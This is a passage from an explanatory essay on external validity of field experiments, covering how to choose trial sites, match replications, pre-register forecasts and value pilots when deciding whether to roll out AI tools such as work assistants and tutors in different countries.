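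The method chose fairly typical routes. In Bangladesh its best single site was the route between Dhaka and Noakhali. The original Gaibandha route was longer and poorer than most, and the researchers had picked it partly because it looked promising. With two sites per country, the best pair in Bangladesh produced more than seven times the benefit of the worst pair. In Pakistan the difference between the best and worst pairs was only 8 percent over all routes, because many decisions there were already clear, but it was 41 percent over the marginal routes.

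Promising sites were a poor choice for a trial because they are unusual. If a policymaker tested the training in the one or two most promising places in Bangladesh, then offered it everywhere or nowhere depending on the average result, the expected outcome was worse than with no trial. Choosing sites at random worked little better under the same rule, since one or two places picked at random may well be unusual too.

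Gechter and colleagues calculated these benefits from their own predictions, so their method was bound to score best. The comparison also puts random sites at a disadvantage, because it pairs them with a crude all-or-nothing rule. When the simulated policymaker used results from promising sites but allowed for how unusual those sites were, it lost much less. So part of the loss comes from how people use a result, not from where the trial took place. The crude rule is realistic, though. The researchers cite a study in which Brazilian municipal officials cared about how many people an experiment had included but not about where it had happened.

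With a fixed budget, more sites are not always better. Each site has set-up costs, so adding sites leaves fewer families to study at each. In these simulations the benefit began to fall at five or six sites in Bangladesh and at three in Pakistan.

Most people evaluating an AI tool have no economic model to start from. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, offer a simpler rule that needs only a description of each place. Trials run at the few most central sites, and every other place uses the result from the site most like it. Suppose five towns have call centres where 10, 20, 30, 80 and 90 percent of the staff are novices. With one trial, the best site is the town with 30 percent, because its distances to the other towns have the lowest total, 140 percentage points. The total for the town with 90 percent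 is 220, even though that town looks most promising for a tool that helps novices. With two trials, in the towns with 20 and 80 percent, the total falls to 30.

The rule's usefulness depends on which features go into it. If the effect depends on whether supervisors check the work, and nobody has recorded that, the "central" town may not be central in any way that matters. *Where to Experiment?* (Bouyamourn, 2025) addresses a related problem, common with AI tools, in which the people who will get the tool differ from those in the existing data.

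### Matching the original study

Slough and Tyson argue that researchers learn little about transfer from a repeat study if its comparator or measurements differ from the original's, because the design may then explain a gap between the results. Suppose an AI assistant raises output by 15 percent in Denmark, where the comparison group has a search engine, and by 5 percent in Vietnam, where it has a free chatbot. The assistant may be less useful in Vietnam, or the different comparison may account for the whole gap. Researchers could check by adding a third group in Vietnam that has only the search engine. If the assistant raises output by 14 percent compared with that group, the Danish result has transferred almost intact. The Vietnamese firm should still expect a gain of 5 percent, because its staff have the chatbot.

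Slough and Tyson recommend changing one thing at a time. Researchers would first run the same design in several settings, then vary the design within one setting, and only then vary both design and setting. Designs count as the same if the comparison and the measurement play the same role in each place, even if the materials differ. A maths test in Accra and one in Leeds can count as the same measurement if both cover the same skills and are equally hard.

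Their result is strict, but it does not mean that every small mismatch will reverse a sign. An unmatched study can still be useful if we know the direction of the mismatch. If people do at least as well with a free chatbot as with a search engine, a 5 percent gain over the chatbot implies a gain of at least 5 percent over the search engine. Perfect matching is often impossible with AI tools anyway, because the company has retired the version the original study used.

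Failure to reproduce the 15 percent would not show that the idea behind the assistant is wrong, either. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, argue that external validity is a property of a mechanism, not of a single finding. The assistant may pass on experienced workers' habits to novices in both countries even if the percentages differ.

### Writing forecasts down first

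If the lender writes down a forecast before the trial, with a range and the reasons for it, the trial can test the lender's judgement about transfer. Without a written forecast, almost any result will look predictable afterwards, because people will attribute a failure of the adviser in Peru to the older shopkeepers and a success to the better model.

The mobile-money work shows how useful it can be to publish predictions before new trials. Gechter and colleagues did this with two prediction methods, which disagreed. The economic model gave very little chance that the training would do harm on the Noakhali route, while the rule based on similarity alone left that possibility open. A harmful result there would be strong evidence against the economic model and almost none against the similarity rule.

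A record of forecasts shows much more about a forecaster's judgment than a single forecast does. If a ministry makes ten forecasts, each with a range that it thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the result, about eight of the ranges should contain it. If only four do, the ministry is almost certainly overconfident, because well-judged ranges would contain four or fewer of the results less than one time in a hundred. The ministry should also check whether its forecasts are more accurate than a simple one, such as "the same effect as in the original study". If they aren't, its careful comparison of people, tools and work has not improved them.

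### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a roll-out costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 300 or nothing. Going ahead at once is worth 0.5 × 300 − 100 = 50 on average. If a perfect pilot first showed whether the tool works, the ministry would pay the 100 only when it does, which is worth 0.5 × (300 − 100) = 100 on average. The ministry should therefore pay no more than 50 for a pilot.

Real pilots make mistakes. If the pilot gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, the plan is worth 70, of which the pilot adds 20. If it is right only two-thirds of the time, the pilot adds nothing. After a bad result the tool would still have a one-in-three chance of working, so its expected benefit would be 300 ÷ 3, which just covers the cost. On average, the ministry would lose nothing by going ahead anyway.

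If the 300 arrives evenly over three years, after which the tool is obsolete, a year-long pilot loses a third of the benefit.

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 50 |
| Perfect pilot, no delay | 100 |
| Perfect pilot, one year | 50 |
| One-year pilot, but the company replaces the tool meanwhile | 30 |
| Two-week check that is right 80 percent of the time | 68 |

The one-year pilot is perfectly accurate but has no net value, because the loss from the delay exactly equals the gain from the information. The fourth row assumes that the new version works in 80 percent of the cases where the old one did, and in 20 percent of the cases where it didn't. Under that assumption, the ministry would have done better to skip the pilot. A quick, fairly rough check does better than either pilot, which is a good reason to take the upper rows of the lender's table seriously.

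The answer changes if a tool that doesn't work also causes damage worth 200. Without a pilot, going ahead is then worth −50 on average, so the ministry would do nothing. Even the slow pilot adds 50 in this case, provided the tool stays the same.

Some evidence remains useful when a new version of an AI product replaces the old one. If a pilot finds that clinics lack the drugs, or that shopkeepers ignore advice they can't afford to follow, that finding will still hold for the next version. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests running one proper trial once the product has settled down, then comparing each new version with the last one among existing users. If the trial found that pupils with an AI tutor gained 8 points, and a new version does 2 points better than the old, the estimate becomes 10. That estimate will be too high if pupils without the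 tutor have improved too. If they now gain 5 points from a free chatbot, the tutor's advantage is only 5, which comparing two versions of the tutor would not show. IDinsight therefore recommends a fresh trial when the users, the product or the alternatives have changed a great deal.

### Whether to demand a local trial everywhere

The case for a local trial before every roll-out is that effects vary, sometimes from helpful to harmful. The Kenyan adviser, for example, helped some owners and harmed others. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the economist Kaushik Basu thinks a Kenyan study is no guide at all to Rwandan policy, because nobody can be certain that a result will hold elsewhere.

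Taken literally, that would rule out learning from one's own country last year. It would also cost money and delay benefits to people who need them. In their Stanford Social Innovation Review essay, Bates and Glennerster give the example of conditional cash transfers, which are payments to poor families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school. Researchers have already run ten randomized trials of them in nine countries, so another in every new country would be a poor use of scarce money. They also describe a trial in rural India that offered parents a kilogram of lentils at each vaccination visit and a set of metal plates when the child was fully immunized. Full immunization reached 39 percent, against 6 percent in comparison communities. If the effect were the same in a region with 100,000 births a year, each year spent on another trial would leave 33,000 more children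 without their full set of vaccines.

The delay is worse for AI because the tools change faster than vaccines do. *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, an essay by Oliver Hanney, predicts that many current trials will be irrelevant by the time journals publish them. Hanney still wants researchers to run such trials, but he objects that they leave out larger questions, such as what happens to countries that export call-centre work. He says those questions need forecasts and economic models.

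Some critics would rather start from local data, even poor data. The development economist Lant Pritchett proposes correcting the data first. Suppose tellers at a Peruvian bank who use an AI assistant serve 25 percent more customers than those who don't. If trials elsewhere show that such comparisons overstate the gain by 15 points, because keener staff take up new tools, the corrected figure is 10 percent. Brien (2026), in *What to Do When the Evidence Wasn’t Made for Your Country*, reports that corrected local data predicted better than the international average in all three published comparisons, on private schools, migrants' wages and microcredit. Three comparisons are few, and the method works only if the bias is similar everywhere. That is doubtful for AI, since the early users in a country with few users are more unusual than those in a country with many. Brien accepts that the international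 average is still the place to start for a new programme with no local history.

Bates and Glennerster argue for a middle position, combining general evidence about how people behave with local facts. They ask what chain of reasoning lies behind a programme, whether the local conditions for it hold, how strong the evidence is for the behaviour it relies on, and whether local staff can deliver it. In the Indian trial, 78 percent of children got at least one vaccine even without the lentils, so most parents could reach a clinic and didn't object to vaccines, but few came back to finish the course. A "similar" place is therefore one where most children start the course and few finish it, and Sierra Leone, Karachi in Pakistan and the Indian state of Haryana all fit. The incentive needn't be lentils, and in Sierra Leone the plan was to test whether clinics could hand out fortified food instead.

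This works well when the mechanism is known, but there are doubts about how often it is. Cartwright and Deaton, in *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials*, object to using trial results to set policy on the basis of a loose claim that two places are alike, since an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. They want researchers to study, within the trial, the factors that are likely to differ elsewhere. Bates and Glennerster admit that there is little evidence on why the Kenyan HIV programme worked so well, although their advice to Rwanda depended on a theory of why it did.

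The lender in Peru is in the same position, because nobody knows whether Kenya's weaker owners lost money through poor judgement or lack of cash. Two weeks of questioning shopkeepers in Lima would show how much cash they have, but not which explanation is right, so a trial is hard to avoid. Giving some owners cash as well as advice would make the trial more useful than a plain repeat, because lenders in other countries could use the answer too.

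If the lender decides to go ahead without waiting, it can still choose by lottery which towns get the adviser first. The towns that get it later then serve as the comparison group, and the lender can stop the roll-out if the early towns do worse.
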